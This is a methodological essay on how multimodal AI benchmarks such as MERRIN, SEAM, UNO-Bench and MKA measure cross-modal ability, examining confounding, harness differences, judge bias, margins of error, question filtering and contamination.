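Wang and colleagues break down the accuracy of their best MERRIN agent by the role of the non-text evidence and, separately, by question type (multiple steps, conflicting sources, or both). The two breakdowns cover the same questions and measure difficulty by that one agent's failure rate.

The counts in this table are inferred from the percentages. The intervals give the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with results on so few questions.

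| Group | Accuracy | Inferred count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step only | 45.8% | 22 of 48 | 33–60% |
| Answer only | 45.3% | 29 of 64 | 34–57% |
| Both roles | 28.0% | 14 of 50 | 17–42% |
| Multi-hop only | 55.2% | 16 of 29 | 38–72% |
| Conflict only | 57.1% | 8 of 14 | 33–79% |
| Multi-hop and conflict | 34.5% | 41 of 119 | 27–43% |

Each set of three counts adds up to 65 correct answers out of 162, which matches the agent's overall accuracy of 40.1%. Only one whole-number split fits the types, because Wang and colleagues also report that 73.5% of the questions, or 119, combine multiple steps with conflict. For the roles, 22 of 48 and 29 of 64 could equally be 27 of 59 and 24 of 53, but this changes the intervals by only a point or two. The agent's accuracy is an average over three runs, so 8 of 14 may be 24 correct answers in 42 attempts. Repeating the same 14 questions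 still gives little information about other questions of that kind.

The combined groups are probably harder for the agent. It answered 45.5% of the questions with a single role correctly, compared with 28.0% of those with both. The gap is 17.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 33. When the questions are grouped by type instead, the gap is 21.4 points, with an interval of about 4 to 38. The two results aren't independent, since the same correct answers appear in both breakdowns.

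By contrast, the data don't support a ranking of the groups with only one role or one type of problem. The interval for conflict-only questions, for example, runs from well below the agent's overall accuracy to nearly twice that accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of multiple steps and conflict significantly increases difficulty. This could mean simply that two problems are worse than one, which the results support. It could also mean that the problems make each other worse, which statisticians call an interaction. To measure an interaction, we would need a fourth group of questions with neither problem:

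interaction = both − multi-hop only − conflict only + neither

With MERRIN's figures, this equals the agent's accuracy on the missing group, single-step questions without conflict, minus 77.8 points. If that accuracy were 77.8%, the effects of the two problems would add up. If it were 65%, the two problems together would lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, and if it were 90%, by less.

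The conclusion also depends on whether we expect the effects to add or to multiply. If the agent got 85% of the missing group right, adding the two effects would predict 27.3% on the combined questions, and multiplying them would predict 37.1%. The actual figure, 34.5%, is higher than the first prediction but lower than the second. MERRIN has no questions in the missing group because every item has at least one of the two type labels. The breakdown by role has the same gap, since a question in which non-text evidence plays neither role would not belong in the benchmark.

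MERRIN also can't show how much audio adds to difficulty, because it classifies audio as video. A question labelled "video" may depend on what someone says, what is shown, or both.

### Why the groups differ in more than modality

Questions in which non-text evidence has both roles probably tend to have more steps than those in which it has only one. They may also involve more obscure subjects, smaller details or answers that are harder to guess. An agent may fail video questions because it has no tool for opening videos. Any of these could lower accuracy in one group of questions even if the mix of modalities made no difference.

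MERRIN also filtered out questions that ChatGPT consistently got right, which complicates the comparison. A group that started out easier would have lost more easy questions, so the remaining groups would be closer in difficulty than the original ones.

In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) call this problem confounding by modality. Researchers can remedy it by keeping the content the same and changing only its form. For Hale's boat, they could give the number 58 in a sentence, in a photograph and in a recording of someone reading it aloud, then ask the same question each time. The subject, the number of steps and the answer would not change.

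### The same content as text and as an image

Tang and colleagues chose four fields that have standard ways of both writing and drawing the same thing. A chess position can be written as a string of letters and numbers or shown as a picture of the board. A molecule can be written as a SMILES string or drawn as a structural diagram. The other two fields are music, in letter notation or on a staff, and networks, as a table of connections or a drawing of points and lines. The benchmark has 3,200 four-option questions, each of which a model can answer from the text or the image alone. This table shows results for five of the 21 models. Agreement is how often a model chose the same answer from the text as from the image.

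| Model | Text | Image | Both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7% | 57.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 56.0% | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 51.9% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 34.7% |

Text was easier for 18 of the 21 models. The other three are small models that did little better than guessing, but one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 4.7 points higher with images, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance on 3,200 questions.

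Changing the form made the questions harder overall, but the effect varied from question to question. If GPT-5's mistakes on the two forms were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, its answers would agree about 53% of the time. Given its accuracy on each form, they could agree at most 83% of the time. They actually agreed 62.7% of the time, which is closer to the first figure, so many of the questions GPT-5 finds hard as images are not the ones it finds hard as text.

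Receiving both forms sometimes lowered performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the text and the image together than with either one alone, although the second form added no information and didn't contradict the first. A benchmark could therefore make a question harder for some models by adding a modality that the question doesn't need.

Even here, the text and image versions differ in more than modality. Tang and colleagues traced some of the errors on text to how models split a string such as a SMILES formula into pieces before processing it. A plain sentence describing the same molecule might be easier, and so might a drawing larger than their 400-pixel images. The advantage of text over images could therefore be larger or smaller with other notations or image sizes.

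### Adding sound to the comparison

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to sound. Each of its 10,220 questions has a context, such as a picture of a barking dog, and four options to match with it. The context and the options are always in different modalities, so text, images and audio give six versions of each question, or 61,320 in all. Comparing versions that swap audio for images shows whether a model does better with one of them, a gap the researchers call modality disparity. A model shows what they call directional imbalance if its score changes when the context and the options trade modalities.

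Models did worst with audio. They did better when the options were text, which Wang, Liu and colleagues take as a sign that models connect the modalities better in one direction than the other. Another, simpler explanation is that a model interprets only one picture when it matches a picture with four written labels, but may need to interpret all four when it matches a label with four pictures. A model that recognises 90% of pictures would recognise all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so it could do worse when the options are pictures even if it connected words and pictures equally well in both directions.

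The content is also less similar across forms than in SEAM. For a question about repeated actions, the text version may give the count ("3 times"), while the video shows a tennis player hitting the ball and the model has to count the hits. For a question about a film, the three forms are a poster, an audio clip from the trailer and a short plot description. All three identify the film, but they are different clues, and any of them could be the hardest for reasons unrelated to modality.

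### Captions and transcripts in UNO-Bench

Chen, Hu and colleagues took questions meant to need both sound and visuals and replaced one of the two with text. In one test, models received the original sound, with captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the images or video. In the other, they received the original visuals, with transcripts of speech and descriptions of other sounds, mostly written by people, in place of the audio. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%.

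| Model | Sound only | Sound and captions | Sound and visuals | Visuals and written sound | Visuals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 | 65.1 | 70.9 | 64.7 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.0 | 45.0 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.1 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 21.1 | 27.3 | 32.6 | 34.3 | 25.4 |

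Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.8 points higher with the visuals than with its own captions of them, so the captions evidently left out details it could use. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Omni scored almost the same either way. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that such models may extract meaning better from language than from images.

But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the captions, is a stronger model than Qwen3-Omni, so the captions may have included details that Qwen3-Omni would have missed in the images, as well as leaving others out. If the two effects cancelled out, Qwen3-Omni's scores would be equal even if it interprets images less well than text.

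Replacing the sound with text gave similar results. For speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.2% with the recordings and 66.0% with transcripts, probably because a transcript leaves out tone and emotion. Some small models did better with written descriptions of environmental sounds than with the sounds themselves. Judging from the percentages, only 156 questions were about such sounds, so the largest gain, 8.3 points for Ming-lite-Omni-1.5, would amount to 13 questions.

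### A law for combined scores

Chen, Hu and colleagues also looked for a formula that predicts how well a model does on combined questions from its scores on separate tests of audio and vision. If A and V are those scores as fractions, their formula is

combined score ≈ 1.0332 × (A × V)^2.1918 + 0.2422

This formula is called the Compositional Law. Its last term is close to the 25% that a model would get by guessing. The rest of the formula multiplies the scores instead of adding them, because a model that is useless at either modality should gain nothing from the other. Since the exponent is above 2, improvements in A and V matter more for models that are already strong.

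Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.4% on audio and 78.7% on vision. From these scores, the formula predicts 70.8% on the combined questions, and the actual score was 70.9%. The formula is less accurate for Qwen3-Omni (47.1% predicted, 42.1% actual) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (41.6% predicted, 44.9% actual), and it ranks these two models in the wrong order.

The formula explains 97.6% of the variation among the models, but there are only nine models, including three from the Gemini family and three from the Qwen family. Several other formulas fit better. One explains 99.9% but implies that being better at audio makes a model worse at combined questions. Chen, Hu and colleagues reject it as implausible, which seems right. Models that are good at audio tend to be good at vision too, so nine models aren't enough to show how much each ability contributes.

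Their derivation doesn't explain the exponent either. It starts from weak models and predicts that their gains are proportional to A × V, which means an exponent of 1. The value of 2.19 comes from fitting the data. The formula also can't hold for very strong models, because it predicts a score of 100% on the combined questions for a model that scored about 93% on both separate tests, and 127.5% for a perfect model.

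The formula is a useful summary of these nine models. It suggests that combined questions are much harder than separate ones for weak models, and that the gap narrows as models improve. A benchmark with different questions would probably need a different exponent.

### Splitting ability and difficulty by modality

An ordinary item response model gives each item one difficulty and each model one ability, so it can't show whether an item is hard because of its image, its text or the need to combine them. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) splits difficulty and ability into base, image, text and cross-modal parts. The method has a simpler version, M2IRT, and a fuller one, M3IRT.

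Each model attempts each item in four formats: with neither the image nor the question, with the image, with the question, and with both. The answer options are always available. In M2IRT, let I be 1 if the model receives the image and 0 otherwise, and let T be the same for the text. Then:

- θ = θ_base + I·θ_image + T·θ_text + I·T·θ_cross
- b = b_base − I·b_image − T·b_text − I·T·b_cross
- a = a_base + I·a_image + T·a_text + I·T·a_cross

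These values go into the logistic formula for the probability of a correct answer. The cross-modal terms apply only when the model has both the image and the text. Uebayashi and colleagues call b_cross the item's cross-modal difficulty, but the name is confusing because the formula subtracts it. A high b_cross means that having both sources makes the item much easier than the separate contributions of the image and the text would make it.

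The first of two invented items is the valve question, which needs both the lamp and the log. The second is a shortcut item, whose text nearly gives the answer away. Both have a base difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1 in every format. The valve item has a b_cross of 2, the shortcut item has a b_text of 2, and all the other difficulty terms are zero. The model has a base ability of 0.1, image and text abilities of 0.5 each, and a cross-modal ability of 1.

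| What the model receives | Valve item | Shortcut item |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 5% | 5% |
| Image | 8% | 8% |
| Text | 8% | 40% |
| Image and text | 75% | 75% |

With both sources, the model's ability is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.1. The difficulty of each item is 3 − 2 = 1, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)), or 75%. An ordinary test would make the items look equally hard. The text-only run shows the difference. (The example ignores guessing. The item response model behind ENEM includes an extra parameter for it, but M2IRT and M3IRT do not.)

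The example also shows a weakness of M2IRT. If the model's cross-modal ability fell to zero, its chance of answering correctly would drop to 52% on both items, even though the shortcut item requires little combining of modalities. M3IRT gives each kind of ability its own discrimination for each item, so cross-modal ability can matter for one item and not for another.

### Testing the method on spoiled benchmarks

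Uebayashi and colleagues tested their method with answers from 24 models (23 for SEED-Bench) to questions from three benchmarks of images and text: MMMU, MathVista (mathematics with figures) and SEED-Bench (general image questions). They added about as many spoiled questions to each benchmark as there were original ones, either by swapping in the image or text of another question or by mixing parts from different questions. Each method then had to choose a small set of questions that would rank the models in the same order as the full original benchmark.

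The table shows results when the chosen set was 10% of all the questions. Each cell gives the rank correlation with the original order, followed by the share of the chosen questions that were spoiled.

| Method | MMMU | MathVista | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2IRT | 0.96; 4% | 0.81; 1% | 0.94; 5% |
| M3IRT | 0.89; 9% | 0.92; 5% | 0.94; 14% |
| Ordinary item response model | 0.50; 32% | 0.81; 27% | 0.86; 31% |
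| Random choice | 0.77; 31% | 0.89; 29% | 0.86; 34% |

Both new methods avoided most of the spoiled questions. This helped with the ranking on MMMU and SEED-Bench, but on MathVista M3IRT was only slightly better than choosing at random, and M2IRT was worse. If half the questions were spoiled, about half of a random selection should be too, but the figure is about 30%, so the proportion in the pools may have been closer to a third.

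On a fourth dataset, both methods still chose fewer spoiled questions than the alternatives but ranked the models less accurately. Uebayashi and colleagues suspect that the original dataset had many poor questions, which made its ranking a bad standard. This may be true, but it also casts doubt on the successful tests. If existing benchmarks contain many shortcut questions, as the researchers argue, a method that finds the best cross-modal questions should sometimes produce a different ranking from the original one.

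The estimated abilities are not very stable either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated cross-modal ability is 0.0 on MMMU and 3.1 on MathVista. Gemini 2.0 Flash's is 4.0 on MathVista, apparently the highest value permitted, and 0.0 on SEED-Bench. The benchmarks test different skills, but a model is unlikely to combine images and text superbly on one and not at all on another. The method probably does not reliably estimate how much each kind of ability contributes to a model's success.

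Uebayashi and colleagues also compared their estimates with human answers. For 200 questions per benchmark, nine crowd workers answered with the image, the text or both. If b_cross reflected a need for both sources that people share, it should be higher for questions on which people did much better with both. The correlation was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, about 0.1 on MMMU and about −0.15 on MathVista. The MathVista result means little because the workers got only 23% right with both sources, less than half the models' average. Together, the three results give only weak support for treating b_cross as a property of the question.

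### Separating dependence from difficulty

Zhang and colleagues object that methods like M3IRT can confuse what an item depends on with how hard it is for the models. Suppose a person can choose the right option from a chart alone, but most models read charts badly and succeed only when the question tells them where to look. The item then seems to require combining the chart and the question because of the models' poor chart reading.

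Their method, SRCoD, also uses a separate program to estimate from each item's content how much of the relevant information is redundant, unique to one source or synergistic. SRCoD uses this estimate as a starting point for an item response model, then adjusts it to fit the models' answers. It gives less weight to estimates that are nearly even across the four categories, since these are little better than no estimate.

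After fitting the model, SRCoD calculates how likely a model of average ability would be to answer the item in each of the four formats. Let p₀ be the probability with only the options, pᵢ with the image, pₜ with the text and p₂ with both. The four scores are:

- Redundant: min(pᵢ, pₜ) − p₀
- Image-dominant: pᵢ − max(pₜ, p₀)
- Text-dominant: pₜ − max(pᵢ, p₀)
- Synergistic: p₂ − max(pᵢ, pₜ)

The highest score determines the item's label. With the probabilities from the invented example, the valve item correctly gets 0.67 for synergy and almost nothing for the rest. The shortcut item gets 0.32 for text dominance and 0.35 for synergy, so it is narrowly mislabelled as synergistic. Its image contributes nothing to the difficulty terms, but the model's image and cross-modal abilities raise the chance of a correct answer when both sources are present. A general improvement in ability can therefore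 look like a property of the item when scores are calculated from responses. The estimate from content should help correct this kind of error.

Zhang and colleagues compared the labels on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks with those of volunteers who had answered with the image or the question hidden.

| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
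| Content only | 46.4% | 26.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary item response model | 50.7% | 38.4% | 49.4% | 46.2% |
| M3IRT | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

Content alone was a poor guide, hardly better than chance on MMMU, but adding it to the models' responses helped. SRCoD's 5.5-point advantage over M3IRT is unlikely to be due to chance on 3,000 items. SRCoD also held up better when Zhang and colleagues used only four or six of their 14 models.

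SRCoD still disagreed with people on almost four items in ten. Some of those disagreements may come from the human labels, because volunteers agreed only moderately with one another about items with a source hidden. Others come from the models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the models read diagrams of molecules badly, SRCoD may overestimate how much an item requires combining sources. Using content reduces the confusion between dependence and difficulty but doesn't remove it.

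Neither method is ready for a benchmark like MERRIN. Both teams tested only multiple-choice questions with images and text, where hiding one source is easy. On the open web, researchers would have to stop an agent from finding any images or videos while leaving the rest of its search unchanged. M3IRT also estimates eight values for each question, four for discrimination and four for difficulty. The nine models that Wang and colleagues ran in their own harness would give only 36 right or wrong answers per question across four formats, which is too few to estimate those values.

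## What a benchmark score supports

On MERRIN, with their built-in search tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29.0% of the questions right and GPT-5.4-mini got 15.6%. It is tempting to conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at combining evidence from different modalities. Written out in full, the argument for this is:

1. A model has to combine evidence from several modalities to answer the questions.
2. Both models could reach that evidence.
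3. The judge graded their answers correctly.
4. The gap is too large to be due to chance.
5. The questions resemble the uses the reader cares about.
6. Therefore, the model with the higher score is better at combining evidence across modalities in those uses.

If one of the premises is false, the higher score may still be evidence of something else, such as a better search tool or a better memory.

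### What the questions need

The removal tests showed that models can answer many benchmark questions without the intended evidence. But even when a benchmark passes such a test, the gap between two models' scores may come from abilities other than using that evidence. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which has 200 tasks where agents must turn files such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and X-rays into reports, spreadsheets or slide decks. The main score is the weighted share of an expert's criteria that the agent meets, counting only criteria that at least one of four older models failed.

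When Singh and colleagues removed Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for viewing images, its score fell 5.9 points from 54.3%. The best and worst of the four models they compared are 6.3 points apart, slightly more than that drop, so differences in coding, writing or thoroughness could account for the ranking, even though images clearly matter.

The images in MKA contribute more than 5.9 points, because without the viewing tool the agent could still process them with code. It sometimes redrew them in text characters that it could read. This worked fairly well on clean technical drawings but failed in case studies with photographs and medical images, where scores fell by 34 to 72 points. Researchers tested only Gemini 4 Carbon without the tool. They would have to test every model this way to find out whether the leading model leads because of its vision.

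*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which visual evidence makes a much larger difference. The 522 questions test judgments that people make at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the images and videos. A high score is evidence that a model interprets scenes well, but because the videos are silent, it provides little evidence about whether the model can combine pictures with sound.

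### Access to the evidence

Wang and colleagues' results for the GPT and Gemini models show how much the harness can affect a comparison. The table gives average accuracy in three settings. The smaller Gemini models are Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Setting | Two GPT models | Four Gemini models | Two smaller Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 12.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Built-in search | 14.1% | 27.5% | 26.2% |
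| Shared harness | 31.5% | 34.8% | 29.6% |

The GPT models trailed the Gemini models by 13.4 points with built-in search but by only 3.3 points in the shared harness. About 8 points of the larger gap existed without any search, so they probably came from memory or guessing. The choice of models also affects the gap, because both GPT models (nano and mini) are small, while two of the four Gemini models are large. Compared with only the smaller Gemini models, the GPT models were 12 points behind with built-in search and 2 points ahead in the shared harness.

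The shared harness also hides differences in how well the models would have read the web pages and videos themselves, because Gemini 3 Flash reads them instead. Someone choosing a search product should probably pay more attention to the scores with built-in tools. Scores from a shared harness are a better starting point for claims about the models themselves, but a result is more convincing if it holds in several harnesses.

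On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 12.8 points when each model answered in a single pass. Guo, Gu and colleagues then ran the models as agents on 388 of the questions, using each company's own coding software. GPT-6 Astra's lead was then 1.6 points, with 59.3% to Claude Fable 5.1's 57.7%. The gap narrowed partly because the Fable 5.1 agent did more work, taking a median of 57 steps per question in Anthropic's software, compared with 14 to 18 in OpenAI's.

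Liu and colleagues point out that many harnesses also drop evidence, passing on the text of search results but not the images. They built one that keeps the images available throughout the search. It raised Kimi K2.6's average score on eight benchmarks from 21.9% to 58.4% without retraining, although some of this gain may come from having search tools rather than from keeping the images.

Settings within a harness also affect scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on the videos in Humanity's Sixth Sense when it could receive up to 500 frames instead of 10. In the shared harness on MERRIN, GPT-5.4-mini scored 8.6 points higher with the most thinking than with none, which is more than twice the gap between the GPT and Gemini models there.

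These problems are hard to spot in a results table that combines scores from different sources. To evaluate VGR-Searcher, Guo, Zhu and colleagues copied published scores for closed-source agents and ran each open-source agent in the harness it was trained with. This is a reasonable way to show each agent at its best, but a gap between two rows may come from the model, the harness or both.

### Grading, guessing and unfinished answers

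Judge models make mistakes, but mistakes that affect all models equally do little harm to a ranking. In MKA, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Singh and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 50 tasks. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. If a model really meets a share p of the criteria, the judge will on average report

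reported share = 0.979p + 0.071(1 − p)

A true score of 50% becomes 52.5%, and a true score of 60% becomes 61.6%. The 10-point gap shrinks to about 9 points, but the order stays the same.

The more serious worry is that a judge may favour its own company's models. Singh and colleagues see no sign of this, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models. This is weak evidence, because GPT-6 Astra might have done even worse with a different judge. Guo, Gu and colleagues ran a better test, in which judges from three companies graded the same answers from five models. One judge was stricter than the others by 2.4 points on average, but it was about equally strict with every model, so the ranking didn't change. Claude Opus 5 gave its own answers a slightly lower score than the other judges gave them.

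A judge that sees only the final answer can also give credit for bad research. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) describes correct answers that rest partly on false evidence, and others that the model recalled from memory after searches that didn't support them.

The answer format can change the ranking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models that Lin and colleagues tested on OmniReasoningBench.

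| Model | Over video, multiple choice | Over video, open-ended | Beyond video, multiple choice | Beyond video, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.6 | 47.7 | 72.0 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.2 | 49.6 | 69.6 | 60.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 54.7 | 47.2 | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38.1 | 36.0 | 60.0 | 58.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on both sets of multiple-choice questions and worse on both sets of open-ended ones, but these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The effect of format is clearer on questions that go beyond the video, where Muse Spark 1.2 led Doubao 2.0 Lite by 2.8 points on multiple-choice questions and by 17.3 points on open-ended ones. The two formats used different questions, which may explain part of the difference, but anyone who saw only the multiple-choice results would think the two models were about equally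 good at such questions.

Unfinished answers are another source of disagreement. Counting a time-out as wrong makes sense for someone who needs an answer within 15 minutes, but the score is then only a lower limit on how well an agent can combine evidence. Gemini Deep Research timed out on a third of MERRIN's questions and scored 33.3%. It would have scored 66.4% if it had eventually answered every unfinished question correctly.

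Other researchers use different rules for agents that reach a limit. When an agent runs out of turns, Liu and colleagues' harness switches off its tools and gives it one last chance to answer. Singh and colleagues grade whatever files an agent has produced when time runs out, but give no credit if it refuses the task. The same agent could get noticeably different scores under these rules.

### The margin of error

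Suppose a model gets 40% of 162 questions right. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 162) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7.5 points, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 32.5% to 47.5%. Six people chose what to write MERRIN's questions about, so the questions are not really a random sample and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

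Wang and colleagues report Gemini 3.1 Pro's score as 40.1 ± 2.8, where 2.8 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same 162 questions. It is not a margin of error that accounts for the choice of questions. A model that gave identical answers on every run would have a standard deviation of zero, but could still score much higher or lower on another 162 questions.

Repeating the test removes only part of the uncertainty. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. If it attempts n questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

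[variance of pᵢ across questions + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / K] / n

If the 2.8 is accurate, chance variation in the results on each question accounts for about half of the variance of a single run. Averaging three runs would reduce the margin of error from 7.5 points to about 6, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at about 5. Reducing it further would require more questions.

The margin of error on the gap between two models also depends on which questions each one got right. Suppose one model answers 65 of the 162 questions correctly and another answers 52, roughly the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-nano in the shared harness. If 18 questions are answered correctly by only the first model and 5 by only the second, the 8-point lead has a margin of error of 5.7 points and is probably real. If the counts are 33 and 20, the margin is 8.7 points and the lead could be due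 to chance. The total scores are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each question to judge the lead.

Singh and colleagues made a paired comparison like this for MKA. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.3 ± 3.2 and GPT-6 Astra scored 50.2 ± 3.3. These intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 4.1 points with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 7.1, so Carbon's lead is probably real. Claude Fable 5.2's 2.2-point lead over Carbon is less certain, with an interval of −0.9 to 5.5. Scale Labs, which publishes the data company Scale AI's leaderboards, warns against reading much into small differences when intervals overlap. This advice is sensible when only the separate intervals are available, but following it can mean missing a real difference.

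Researchers can also use repeated runs to measure consistency. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks about scientific images and counts a task as solved only if the model gets it right in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. Both solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, so they would have scored about the same if one correct answer were enough. Requiring three correct answers suits scientific work, where people need to rely on a single answer, but the score then measures reliability as well as the ability to read images.

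### How the questions were chosen and how they age

Removing the questions that one model answers correctly can create a score gap between equally good models. Suppose two models each answer 100 of 200 candidate questions correctly, including 60 that both get right. If the writers drop the 100 questions that the first model got right, the second model scores 40% on the remaining 100, while the first will get only a few right by luck if it tries again.

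MERRIN's filtering against ChatGPT may have removed more of the questions that suit OpenAI's search tool than of those that suit Google's. This could help explain why built-in search added about 2 points for the GPT models but 7.5 for the Gemini models. The effect may be small, though, because ChatGPT's website may not have been running either of the GPT models tested.

Filtering with models from several companies reduces this problem. For MKA, Singh and colleagues used two models from Google and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI, none of which they later ranked. They also report scores on all the criteria, including the easy ones. On those scores, the four ranked models stay in the same order, but the gap between first and last narrows from 6.3 points to 3.9.

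Changes to the web also make it harder to compare scores from different dates. If a new model scored 55% on MERRIN in December, some of the improvement since April might come from new web pages. Researchers could check this by rerunning an older model in December. If Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 46% instead of 40%, the fair comparison would be between 55% and 46%. Changes can also lower scores, for example when someone deletes a video or the correct answer changes. Guo, Gu and colleagues avoid most of these problems by keeping copies of their images and videos.

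Leaked answers can also inflate a score. If the answers to 10% of MERRIN's questions (about 16) appeared online and a model that would otherwise score 40% found them all, its score would rise to 46% (10% + 0.9 × 40%). This 6-point increase is smaller than the margin of error, so nobody could detect the leak from the score alone.

One defence is to limit who sees the questions. Scale Labs lists a model only if its developer is encountering the prompts for the first time. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Scale tested most models on its puzzle benchmark EnigmaEval after the benchmark's release, and marks those results with a warning about contamination. The 200 tasks in MKA are private, and only a separate set of ten is public.

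Keeping the questions private makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them, and it doesn't prevent the benchmark's makers from using them. Google DeepMind wrote MKA and has models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis runs the public leaderboard, which provides some independence, and Google's models didn't come first. Rijo (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* that Google's blog post announced that Carbon was second in quality without naming the model that beat it.

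### Current scores and other uses

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models seem to have no published MERRIN scores. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* notes that models now master within months benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, so the best MERRIN score from April, 40.1%, is probably well below what current agents could achieve. On OmniReasoningBench, which requires both sound and picture, two older models have the highest published scores, Gemini 3.7 Flash with 57.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 57.1%.

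The newest models have scores on benchmarks that cover fewer modalities. MKA covers text, documents and images, but not sound or video. VIALS-AA covers still images from scientific work, Humanity's Sixth Sense covers images and silent video, and AudioMultiChallenge covers spoken conversations. The MKA scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), and the Humanity's Sixth Sense and AudioMultiChallenge scores come from Scale Labs.

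| Benchmark | Modalities besides text | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| MKA | Images and documents | Claude Fable 5.2, 57%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 54%; Claude Opus 5.5, 53% |
| VIALS-AA | Images | Gemini 4 Carbon, 64%; GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Images and silent video | Gemini 4 Argon, 55.4% ± 4.2; GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% ± 4.1 |
| AudioMultiChallenge | Speech | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 60.4% ± 4.5; Gemini 4 Argon, 58.4% ± 4.5 |

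Scores on these benchmarks are good evidence that the leading models can use images in difficult tasks. They don't support ranking those models on audio-visual questions, because none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can combine audio with visual information.

The rankings also don't carry over reliably from one visual benchmark to another. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 9 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense and by 2 points on VIALS-AA, but it was about 3 points behind on MKA. The 2- and 3-point gaps may be due to chance. The 9-point gap probably isn't, so a model can be clearly better at guessing what is about to happen in a video without being clearly better at producing a report from a floor plan.

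A benchmark's results for a single field may rest on too few tasks to show which model is best in that field. Artificial Analysis reports separate results for each of MKA's ten fields, and no model leads in all of them, but each field has just 20 tasks. If scores vary about as much within a field as they do overall, the margin of error for one field is 10 points or more, so many fields could have a different leader with a different set of tasks. A hospital would learn more from testing two or three leading models on its own scans than from the healthcare ranking.

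A high rank doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### What a benchmark report should print

Readers could check most of the argument for themselves if reports included the following:

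- **Modalities:** what each question needs, and how every model's score changes without each modality.
- **Models and dates:** the exact version, the thinking setting and the date of the run. For open-web benchmarks, the report should include an older model tested at the same time.
- **Harness:** the tools, the limits and the number of video frames, and whether the model received the images and sound itself or another model's description of them.
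- **Uncertainty:** the margin of error based on the number of questions and, separately, the spread over repeated runs.
- **Results for each question:** which models got it right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page does this for 19 models and 1,792 questions from that exam, although 61% of the cells are empty.
- **Grading:** the judge model, how often it wrongly passed or failed an answer, and how the researchers counted time-outs and refusals.
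- **Filtering:** which models the writers used to remove easy questions, and the scores before filtering if they have them.
- **Exposure:** when the questions and answers became public, and which developers had access to them before the test.
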